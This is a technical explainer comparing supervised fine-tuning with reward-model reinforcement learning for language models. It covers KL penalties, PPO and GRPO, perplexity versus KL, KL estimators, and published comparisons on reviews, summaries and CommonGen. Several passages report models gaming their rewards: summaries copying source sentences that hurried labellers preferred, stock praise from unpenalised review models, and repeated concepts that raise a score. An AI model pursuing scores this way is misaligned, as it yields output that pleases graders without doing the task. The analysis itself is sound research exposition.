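# Reinforcement learning from a reward model versus supervised fine-tuning for text generation: control, reward, and distance from the base model

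## How do imitation and reward optimisation train a text generator?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text to produce a base model, which can continue almost any passage in almost any style. They then train it further for a particular job, such as summarising articles or writing favourable film reviews.

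Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model gives to reference texts, which somebody wrote or chose in advance as examples of good work. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own texts, a scoring function rates them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A comparison of the two methods has to measure both the trained model's score and its distance from the starting model, because it is easy to raise the score by letting the model move further from where it started.

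### Text as a series of choices

The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities. For a prompt x and a continuation y of n tokens,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

In RL, the policy, written π, is the rule that picks actions. Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022) apply this term to text generation in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and an episode ends at an end-of-sentence token or a length limit. The score usually comes only at the end of the episode and applies to the whole text.

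GPT-2, the 2019 model used in several of the early experiments, can produce any of 50,257 tokens at each position. The number of possible 48-token continuations therefore has 226 digits, which is too many to score them all. Imitation and reward optimisation both train on samples instead, and much of the difference between them is in where the samples come from.

### The two objectives

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the reference text:

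SFT loss = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Training averages this over all the reference texts. A token given probability 0.5 by the model adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pretraining uses the same loss. In fine-tuning, however, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model is trained to write responses and not the user's questions.

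RL maximises an expected score, usually minus a charge for distance:

RL objective = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here r is the reward, and E is an average over prompts and over texts that the policy generates. The reference model ρ is a frozen model, normally a copy of the policy from before RL began. It may be the base model, or an SFT model if the developers ran SFT first, as they often do. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] over the policy's own texts. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but limits how far training can raise the reward.

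In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of this objective to GPT-2 at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy's output and keeps the policy in the region where the reward is still trustworthy. In their style tasks, the human judges rated only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also found that β doesn't reliably predict how far a model will move from the base model, because runs with the same β and different random seeds finished at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the KL exceeded a chosen target and lowering it when the KL fell short.

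The KL penalty is common but optional. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, writes the RL objective as the expected value of a yes-or-no reward, with no KL term. Lambert reports that many RL systems for reasoning now omit the term.

### One prompt, two updates

Sifa and colleagues gave a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 up to 64 tokens of a film review and had it write the next 48 as favourably as possible, regardless of the opening's mood. An invented example of such an opening is "I went in expecting very little, and for the first half hour".

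An SFT step needs the rest of the review as the reviewer wrote it, and the experimenters kept only reviews labelled positive. Suppose this one continues "the film charmed me". In a single pass, the model assigns each of those words a probability given everything before it, say 0.2 for "the", 0.3 for "film" and 0.01 for "charmed". The update adjusts the model's parameters to raise all of these probabilities, and "charmed" has the most influence on the update because the model gave it the lowest probability. The loss doesn't distinguish between "delighted" and "bored" as alternatives to "charmed", because the reviewer wrote neither.

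In the RL step, the model writes its own continuations and does not use the reviewer's ending. One continuation might end in "a lovely, generous film", and in another the writer might keep checking a watch. A classifier that the experimenters had trained on sentiment-labelled reviews scores each continuation for positivity. Suppose the scores are 0.92 and 0.15.

Next comes the penalty. At the very first step it is nil, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. Later in the run the policy might give the enthusiastic text 20 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The log of 20 is about 3, and with β at 0.1, the starting value in this experiment, the text loses 0.3 and keeps 0.62. If the gloomy text is as probable as ever, it keeps its 0.15. The average of the two is 0.385, so one text stands 0.235 above it and the other 0.235 below. RL researchers call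 this difference from the expected result the advantage, and it sets the size and sign of the update:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction that moves the parameters to make y more probable. In this simple version, the update makes every token of the enthusiastic text more likely, including those unrelated to its enthusiasm, and every token of the gloomy text less likely. An SFT update has the same form, but its weight is always 1 and it uses a text from another source instead of y.

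### Where the score comes from

Some rewards need no learning from preferences, such as word overlap with a reference text or a check that an answer is correct. For qualities that only people can judge, developers train a reward model. Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute marks, so they asked for comparisons. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers text A to text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

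P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the text's score. When two texts have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every text's score would change nothing. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice a person made. Ziegler and colleagues used a four-way version, in which labellers picked the best of four continuations. They collected about 5,000 such choices for style tasks and 60,000 for summaries.

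The human comparisons used to train the reward model are noisy. On four-way comparisons for sentiment and for one of the summary tasks, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random picks would agree 25% of the time. On sentiment, they agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time. If all the comparisons concern texts from the original model, the reward model also has no training data on the texts that a much-changed policy will write. Ziegler and colleagues addressed this by collecting judgements on the policy's new output and retraining the reward model during training, which helped with summaries but made little difference for style.

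### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, was the usual algorithm in the early work. It estimates the advantage with a value network, a second copy of the model that predicts at each token how much reward the finished text will receive. A token gets credit if the predicted reward rises after it, even in a poor text. PPO then takes several update steps on the same batch of texts. To keep those steps small, it tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. With the common limit of 0.2, which Sifa and colleagues used, a good token stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more probable, and a bad one once it has become 20% less probable. This limit applies to each round of updates, while the KL penalty restrains the policy's total drift from the base model over training.

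Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in its work on mathematical reasoning, drops the value network, which saves the memory needed for an extra model. The policy generates a group of texts for one prompt, and each text's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two texts out of eight pass a yes-or-no check, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the rewards. Lambert reports that Liu and colleagues (2025) would remove the division because it gives too much weight to prompts on which nearly all the texts succeed or nearly all fail. He replies that a prompt with one success in many attempts may be exactly where the model has most to learn.

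### Authorship, bad texts and the target

RL trains a model on texts generated by its current policy, which researchers call on-policy data, while SFT can use texts from other sources. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts expert-annotated examples in SFT with the model's own output in RL. SFT can also use the model's own output, however. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on texts from a larger model, and also on correct answers that the model itself had written before training. Because RL texts come from the current policy, the model learns to continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes. Under SFT, every prefix in training comes from the reference author, although in use the model must continue from its own.

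The two methods also differ in how bad texts lose probability. The watch-checking review became less likely in the RL step because the policy generated it and the classifier gave it a low score. SFT never trains on such a text, and lowers its probability only as a side effect of raising that of other texts. In RL, texts with below-average rewards lose probability over many samples whether or not an average is subtracted from the reward. Lambert shows that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. Without the subtraction, a text that fails under a yes-or-no reward gets a weight of zero, but it still loses probability as better texts gain it.

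The two methods also differ in whether their training target specifies the proportions of different kinds of text. If half the favourable reference reviews praise the acting and half the photography, the SFT loss is lowest for a model that does the same. With a reward model, if both kinds of review score 0.9, every mixture of them has the same expected reward, including one that is all acting, and only the KL penalty distinguishes one mixture from another. This is one cause of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's probability on a few outputs although many others are as good.

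### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence makes the contrast between a whole distribution and a score precise. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log[p(y) / q(y)]

The order of the two distributions in a KL divergence matters because the divergence averages over texts drawn from the first. It is called the reverse KL when the policy comes first and the forward KL when the other distribution does.

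Let the data be the reviews just described, half on acting and half on photography, and let a policy write about acting 90% of the time. The forward KL is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The reverse KL is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The gap widens as the policy narrows:

| Policy: acting / photography | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
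| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Forward KL has no upper bound in this example. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves more generally that forward KL goes to infinity as the model's probability for any group of texts present in the data goes to zero. Reverse KL levels off at log 2 in this example, about 0.69, because it averages over the policy's own samples, and a policy that never writes about photography produces no photography samples. Reverse KL becomes large when the policy often writes what the data almost never contains. If the data were 0.999 acting and 0.001 photography and the policy wrote half and half, the reverse KL would be 2.76 and the forward KL 0.69.

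SFT minimises the forward KL from the data to the policy. Its average loss equals that divergence plus the entropy of the data, which measures their variety and does not change with training. For the 90/10 policy, the loss is 1.20, of which 0.51 is divergence and 0.69 is entropy. With a finite set of reviews, the exact minimum would be a model that generates only those reviews, so developers stop training well before that point.

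RL samples from the policy and penalises its reverse KL from the reference model. As Chen and colleagues explain, maximising this penalised objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL between the policy and an ideal policy, which is the reference model reweighted in favour of high reward. Without the penalty, this equivalence no longer holds, and RL maximises only the reward score.

The direction of the KL divergence can matter a good deal in practice. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test in which a 3-billion-parameter model learned to match a teacher's probabilities, once with forward KL and once with reverse KL. On recent news that the model had not known before, it reached 38% accuracy with forward KL and 11% with reverse. On tool use, its accuracy rose from 34% to 66% with forward KL and to 56% with reverse. These results fit the formula, since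 reverse KL gives only a small penalty for leaving out a fact that the model hardly ever produces. The comparison somewhat favours forward KL, because the experimenters kept the other settings from their main forward-KL runs and did not retune them for reverse.

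## Do perplexity and KL divergence measure the same thing?

Many fine-tuning studies report perplexity rather than KL divergence as a sign of how far a model has drifted or whether its text is still fluent. The two measures are related, but they can move in opposite directions. Researchers also use "perplexity" for two different quantities, only one of which is directly linked to the KL penalty in RL.

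### Two quantities with one name

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model assigns probability 0.1 to every token in a text, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. This definition does not specify where the text comes from or which model scores it.

Reference-text perplexity measures how well the tuned model predicts texts written in advance, usually by people. It is the exponential of the per-token SFT loss, so SFT lowers it directly. Franca and Tong (2026) point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that when models share a test set and a tokenizer, a lower value always means a closer match to the data, because the entropy part of the loss is the same for all of them.

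For sample perplexity, the tuned model instead writes the texts, and a frozen model scores them. The frozen model here is the base model unless stated otherwise. A low value means the frozen model gives those texts a high probability.

Studies of pretraining have long reported reference-text perplexity. Research on diffusion language models usually reports sample perplexity. These models revise many positions of a text in parallel instead of writing from left to right, and computing the exact probability they assign to a given text is generally impractical.

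Studies of RL vary more in which text they score. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) scores the preferred replies in its test set, so its figures are reference-text perplexities. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy and colleagues) lists its film-review metric simply as perplexity under GPT-2. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) describes perplexity as a property of generated continuations in its methods section, but as a property of reference text in the caption of one results table. This ambiguity affects the paper's advice to run PPO only when the SFT model's perplexity is below 20, which could mean either that the model should fit the corpus well or that its output should be predictable.

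### Entropy plus KL

The link between sample perplexity and KL takes one line of algebra. For any text y, with π the policy and ρ the base model,

−log ρ(y) = −log π(y) + log[π(y) / ρ(y)]

Now average over texts that the policy writes. The first term on the right becomes the policy's entropy, H(π), and the second becomes its KL divergence from the base model:

E[−log ρ(y)] = H(π) + KL(π ‖ ρ)

For texts of L tokens, sample perplexity is exp(S/L), where S is this sum. Franca and Tong base their criticism of sample perplexity on this identity, as do Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) in *Generative Frontiers*. If entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token (nats are the unit used with natural logarithms) and KL stays the same, perplexity drops by 26%. If KL also rises by 0.3 nats per token, perplexity doesn't change.

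*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a small example. A base model has five possible outputs with probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25), and only the first three pass a yes-or-no check. We count each output as one token. The base model passes the check half the time, so keeping only the passing outputs, in their original proportions, doubles their probabilities. The resulting filtered model has probabilities (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), and its KL divergence from the base model is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The table also includes a lopsided model from the same paper, with probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), and three models that each give only one output.

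| Model | Entropy | KL from base | Sum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.57 | 0 | 1.57 | 4.8 |
| Filtered model | 1.05 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 5.7 |
| Lopsided model | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.73 | 5.6 |
| Always the second output | 0 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 4.5 |
| Always the first output | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| Always the fourth output (fails the check) | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4.0 |

The filtered and lopsided models have nearly the same perplexity, although the lopsided one is almost twice as far from the base model in KL. The model that always gives the second output has more than double the filtered model's KL, but its perplexity is lower than the base model's. Ranking the models by perplexity would put this collapsed model ahead of the filtered one.

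Perplexity catches some kinds of collapse. A model that always gives the first output has a perplexity of 10, because the base model rarely produces that output. But the model with the lowest perplexity in the table fails the check every time. Franca and Tong prove more generally that always giving the scoring model's single most probable text minimises sample perplexity, so a generator that does this scores better than one that reproduces the scoring model perfectly.

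The same paper shows that the problem also arises in less extreme cases. One of its generators repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens of a web-text corpus in order of frequency, producing the same incoherent text every time. Its perplexity under GPT-2 large is 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. On a corpus of short news texts, a similar list of 64 tokens scores 29.4, compared with 56.9 for the real texts.

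Reference-text perplexity would have shown the narrowing in the five-output example. If the reference set contains the three good outputs in the filtered model's proportions, perplexity on that set is 2.9 for the filtered model and 7.1 for the lopsided model. The model that always gives the second output has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to the other two good outputs.

Subtracting the entropy from the average negative log-probability gives the KL, but the entropy usually isn't known for diffusion models. Pynadath and colleagues instead use the entropy of token frequencies within each text, assuming that it ranks models in the same order. The repeated list of 400 tokens is a counterexample, because its token-frequency entropy is higher than that of real text even though its entropy across samples is zero. By contrast, an ordinary language model trained with RL computes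 the probability of each token as it writes, so experimenters can estimate entropy, KL and perplexity from the same samples and have little reason to report only perplexity.

### Temperature and the scoring model

Sampling temperature changes perplexity without any training. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens. In the five-output example, sampling the base model at temperature 0.5 lowers its perplexity from 4.8 to 4.5. The model that always gives the second output also has a perplexity of 4.5, but its KL from the base model at temperature 1 is 1.51, compared with 0.03 for the base model sampled at temperature 0.5.

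Pynadath and colleagues found that varying the temperatures of three diffusion models between 0.875 and 1 could reverse their ranking on perplexity. They recommend running each model at a range of temperatures, plotting perplexity against entropy, and comparing models at the same entropy. The best model still depended on which measure they matched. Duo had the best perplexity at the entropy typical of web text, but CANDI did best on entropy when they compared the models at web text's perplexity.

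The same caution applies to a KL measured at temperature 1, which describes the policy's full distribution. If the evaluators then use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the texts they judge come from a different distribution with zero entropy. Ahmadian and colleagues used greedy decoding by default in their evaluations.

The choice of scoring model matters because the KL term in the identity is the distance from that model. If GPT-2 large scores the output of a 7-billion-parameter policy, perplexity reflects the policy's entropy plus its distance from GPT-2 large, not from its own base model. In the extreme case, if the scoring model gave each of the five outputs a probability of 0.2, every row of the table above would have a perplexity of 5. A similar mismatch arises when RL starts from an SFT model, because developers then usually measure KL from the SFT model,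 whereas perplexity under the base model reflects distance from the base model.

### Tokens, texts and length

The scale of a KL value also depends on whether it covers one token or a whole text. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the KL of a whole text is the expected sum of the KLs at each token, given the tokens the policy has already written. A 48-token continuation with an average of 0.1 nats per token therefore has a whole-text KL of 4.8 nats.

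Leaving out whether a KL value is per token or per text can change what a result means. Haque and colleagues give their KL target as a mean of 6.0 nats per token. Taken literally, that would let a typical token become about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, which would barely constrain the policy. A target of 6 nats for a whole text would be fairly strict.

Length also affects the two measures differently. Whole-text KL adds up over tokens, so a policy can lower it by writing shorter texts without getting closer to the reference model at each token. Perplexity divides by length, either separately for each text before averaging or once over all the tokens pooled together. Suppose a 10-token text has a total negative log-probability of 40 and a 90-token text has a total of 180. Averaging the two per-token figures, 4 and 2, gives 3 and a perplexity of about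 20. Pooling all 100 tokens gives 2.2 and a perplexity of about 9. Only the pooled version keeps the identity exact when lengths vary.

### An example from 2024

Ahmadian and colleagues set out to show that PPO is needlessly complicated for training on human preferences. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic and compared several methods:

- REINFORCE, the simplest RL method here, treats the whole reply as one action and subtracts a running average from its reward.
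- REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) writes k replies to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others.
- Vanilla policy gradient treats each token as an action, as PPO does, but without PPO's limits on the size of an update.
- RAFT writes k replies and applies the SFT loss to the best one.
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

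The table below orders their measurements by reply length. The diversity columns give the share of distinct words and distinct word pairs. The win rate is the percentage of replies that GPT-4, used in place of human judges, chose over the dataset's preferred reply.

| Method | Length (tokens) | Reference-text perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 104.4 | 33.8 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 61.9 |
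| RAFT, k = 4 | 62.4 | 30.1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 60.6 | 27.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 58.6 | 29.2 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 52.8 | 28.9 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 47.2 | 27.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 39.0 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 16.5 | 40.4 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 32.0 |

The perplexity column measures how well each tuned model predicts replies that people preferred, so PPO's high figure doesn't show that it moved furthest from its starting point. The figure may partly reflect PPO's short replies, since a model that has learned to stop after about 16 tokens will give low probability to a reply that continues past that point. The table has no row for the SFT model from which training began, so it doesn't show how much any method changed the perplexity. It also doesn't include KL, and the study's KL curves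 can't be paired with these perplexities because they come from a different family of models, Pythia.

The diversity columns add little to the length column. Both diversity scores rise whenever replies get shorter, as expected, since longer texts have more chances to repeat a word. PPO's high diversity scores are therefore weak evidence that its replies were more varied.

### Estimating KL from samples

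Computing KL exactly would require summing over every possible text, so a reported KL is nearly always an estimate. The plain estimator averages log[π(y) / ρ(y)] over texts sampled from the policy. It is correct on average, but a small sample can give a negative result even though the true KL is never below zero. For example, the lopsided model above produces the first output half as often as the base model does, so each sample of that output contributes log(1/2) ≈ −0.69 to the average.

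Many RL libraries use an alternative that John Schulman proposed in a 2020 blog post:

log[π(y) / ρ(y)] + ρ(y) / π(y) − 1

This estimate is never negative. The added ratio averages 1 over the policy's texts, so in theory the extra terms cancel. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) offers a third option, which computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled text, then adds up the results. This estimator is also never negative, and the paper proves that it is never noisier than the plain one.

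They tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write favourable film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 texts per prompt. With one text per prompt in each estimate, the means and standard deviations were:

| Estimator | Estimated KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| Schulman's | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| Exact at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

Schulman's estimator was far noisier, and its average was too low. Amini and colleagues attribute the noise to unfavourable reviews, which the original model often writes but the tuned model hardly ever does. When the tuned model does write one, the ratio ρ(y) / π(y) is very large. They attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing that ratio.

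This matters particularly for collapsed models. In the five-output example, Schulman's formula returns 1.51 + 0.22 − 1 = 0.73 every time for the model that always gives the second output, less than half the true KL. The cancellation fails because the policy never produces the other four outputs. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of producing them, the estimator would be right on average, but the missing 0.78 would come only from those rare draws.

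Tang and Munos found the opposite in a small simulation, where Schulman's estimator had a lower error than the plain one. The two results are compatible if the added ratio lowers the error while the policy still covers most of what the reference model writes, and raises it once the policy has stopped producing some of that text.

A noisy KL estimate can also harm training. Amini and colleagues used RLOO to train 18 models with the plain estimator and 18 with their own, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with their estimator, and among models with a KL below 5 the share was 95%. Some of the spread in published comparisons of reward and KL may therefore come from the estimator rather than the training method.

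### Estimates inside the training loss

Even an accurate estimate of KL can produce the wrong penalty, depending on where developers put it. They can subtract the estimate from the reward, as in the film-review update described earlier, or add it to the loss and have the software differentiate it, an approach GRPO made popular. Tang and Munos show that the second option generally does not give the gradient of the KL, because the software treats the sampled texts as fixed even though changing the policy changes which texts it generates. With the plain estimator, the resulting gradient averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Schulman's estimator instead gives the gradient of the forward KL, which moves training toward a different final policy.

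Token-by-token penalties also ignore how a word affects later divergence. Suppose an odd opening word leads the policy into thirty more words that the reference model would rarely write. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the gradients of both penalties and explains that a whole-text penalty counts everything that follows against the opening word, whereas a token-level penalty counts only that word's own divergence.

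*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with RLOO's way of computing advantages. The plain estimator was stable in the reward, where its gradient is correct, but caused instability in several runs in the loss. Schulman's estimator led to partial or complete collapse in the reward at every β tested, but was stable in the loss despite its incorrect gradient.

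Of the two stable arrangements, putting the plain estimator in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%. Two studies that report the same β may therefore have trained under quite different constraints. Comparing them requires measuring KL after training, with the same estimator, prompts and temperature for both.

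## Which method did better when both were tried on the same tasks?

Comparisons across papers are unreliable for the reasons just given, so the best evidence comes from studies that trained one base model both ways and scored the results together. In those studies, RL usually scored higher when the base model could already do the task passably, and SFT scored higher when it couldn't. SFT followed by RL most often scored best. These results depend heavily on who or what did the scoring, because evaluations often reuse the score that RL trained the model on.

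### Style and summaries in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used RL to make a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Three labellers compared continuations for each of 1,024 test passages, and the majority preferred the RL model to its starting model on 88% of passages for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. The starting model had already gone through SFT on BookCorpus, a large collection of books, although OpenAI's summary of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), calls it the base GPT-2. The experiment included no model trained with SFT on cheerful or descriptive writing, so neither percentage compares RL with SFT on those styles.

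A third percentage, 77%, compares two RL models with different rewards, rather than RL with SFT. Labellers preferred the cheerful RL model, whose reward came from 5,000 human choices between continuations, 77% of the time over a model whose reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The paper's introduction describes the second model as fine-tuned to "a supervised sentiment network", which can be misread as SFT. More human data made little difference here, as labellers split almost evenly between models trained with 5,000 choices and with 20,000.

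The direct comparison between SFT and RL was on summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles (CNN/Daily Mail). The SFT model learned from each dataset's reference summaries. The RL model never used those summaries and learned from 60,000 human choices. Labellers preferred the RL model's summaries to the SFT model's on 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of articles. The SFT model scored higher on both datasets by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference summary. Each cell in the table below gives the Reddit figure first and the news figure second.

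| Model | Average ROUGE | Sentences copied from the source | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.6 / 20.6 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 |
| SFT | 11.9 / 31.1 | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 |
| RL | 11.2 / 28.7 | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| SFT, then RL | 12.5 / 31.6 | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |

The RL model had learned to copy whole sentences, though somewhat selectively. It copied the opening three words of 78% of news articles, but only 1% of those that began with a label such as "Winner:". Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the RL model's summaries were more accurate than those of the SFT model, which paraphrased and often swapped names or ran separate sentences together. The experimenters judged accuracy themselves, so this result doesn't depend on the labellers.

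The labellers' preferences are harder to interpret. They chose the RL summaries over the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better than the RL summaries. The researchers disagreed, finding the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI concluded that labellers in a hurry were picking whichever summary copied from the source. The 97% partly measures how well RL learned to copy. The ranking of the combined method also depends on the measure used. SFT followed by RL had the best ROUGE of the four models but lost to RL alone in 80% and 74% of the labellers' comparisons.

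### Seven tasks in 2022

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. Their GRUE benchmark consists of seven writing tasks, with one small base model for each. One is the film-review task described earlier, with its small GPT-2. The other six used a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a model that encodes an input text and then writes an output:

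- CommonGen: write a sensible sentence containing a given set of concepts.
- CNN/Daily Mail: summarise a news article.
- ToTTo: describe the highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table.
- WMT-16: translate from English to German.
- NarrativeQA: answer a question about a story.
- DailyDialog: reply in an everyday conversation.

Each RL run optimised a single reward, but the evaluation covered all of the task's metrics to show whether improving one made others worse.

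The study also tested its own variant of PPO, called Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO). Most of the tokens a model can choose at each position make no sense in context, so NLPO restricts the choice. It keeps a second copy of the policy and updates it at intervals. At each position, it finds the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of 0.9 under this copy, and sets the probability of all others to zero while the policy generates its training texts. The KL penalty ties the policy to a fixed model, whereas this mask comes from a copy that is a few rounds old, so it reflects some of what the policy has already learned in training.

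The table below gives the results on film reviews. A classifier assigned the sentiment scores, and the last two columns are average ratings by people.

| Model | Sentiment | Perplexity | Rated sentiment | Rated coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| SFT | 0.539 | 35.5 | 3.43 | 3.51 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
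| SFT, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| SFT, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| PPO without penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| NLPO without penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 4.41 | 3.16 |

With a KL penalty, both RL methods, PPO and NLPO, beat SFT on sentiment and perplexity. Even at the strictest of three KL targets, PPO had a sentiment score of 0.546 and a perplexity of 33.1. Removing the penalty raised PPO's sentiment score by 0.236, but it also raised perplexity by 8, and people rated the text as clearly less coherent. The unpenalised models produced stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the opening was about. NLPO's lead over PPO was smaller than the spread between runs with different random seeds.

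Besides its general limits as a measure, perplexity favors RL in this comparison because it uses GPT-2 as the reference. The KL penalty keeps the RL policy close to GPT-2, and the SFT loss has no such term.

The result also depends on the discount factor, which reduces the end-of-text reward for earlier tokens. At 0.95, the first of 48 tokens received about 9% of that reward, and PPO reached a sentiment score of 0.605 with a perplexity of 33.5. With no discounting, every token got full credit, and sentiment rose to 0.651, but perplexity rose to 41.0, worse than SFT's. At 0.5, only the last few tokens received any noticeable reward, and PPO did worse than SFT on both measures, with a sentiment score of 0.511 and a perplexity of 35.9. Penalised RL can therefore beat SFT on both measures on this task, but only with suitable settings.

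### Five times more data

Ramamurthy and colleagues also concluded that RL with a learned reward did better than SFT with five times more data. Their evidence for this comes only from film reviews. They trained a sentiment classifier on 2,000 labelled reviews and used it as the reward for PPO, which reached a score of 0.598. SFT on 10,000 favourable reviews reached 0.539.

The factor of five is weak evidence of how much data each method needs, because SFT hardly benefited from extra data. It scored 0.531 with 1,000 favourable reviews and 0.539 with 10,000. This is probably because favourable reviews tend to open favourably, so SFT had few examples of a negative opening that turns into praise, and more reviews of the same kind wouldn't supply them. RL trained on both kinds of opening and received a score for each attempt.

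The comparison also favours RL because the evaluation used the same type of classifier as the reward, trained on the full set of labels, so RL was optimising something very close to the evaluation score. The labels did matter, since PPO with a reward classifier trained on no labels scored 0.492, about the same as the base model. The practical argument has some force, because marking a review as favourable takes much less work than writing one.

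### Where the base model was weak

SFT did clearly better than reinforcement learning on CommonGen and ToTTo, where the base model did very badly. The table gives the CommonGen test scores. ROUGE-2 counts word pairs shared with human-written sentences, and CIDEr also measures similarity to those sentences but gives more weight to distinctive wording. The PPO row uses the most successful of six rewards.

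| Model | ROUGE-2 | CIDEr | Concepts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.016 | 6.2 | 91.1% |
| PPO | 0.117 | 9.2 | 73.4% |
| SFT | 0.215 | 16.4 | 94.5% |
| SFT, then PPO with a METEOR reward | 0.234 | 16.8 | 97.7% |

RL can only reinforce texts that the policy generates. If a model given "dog, frisbee, throw, catch" never produces a sensible sentence about a dog and a frisbee, RL has no good output to reinforce. In early runs, the policy learned to repeat the listed concepts because this raised its reward. The experimenters then subtracted a point for repeating phrases from the prompt, but the models still fell far short of SFT.

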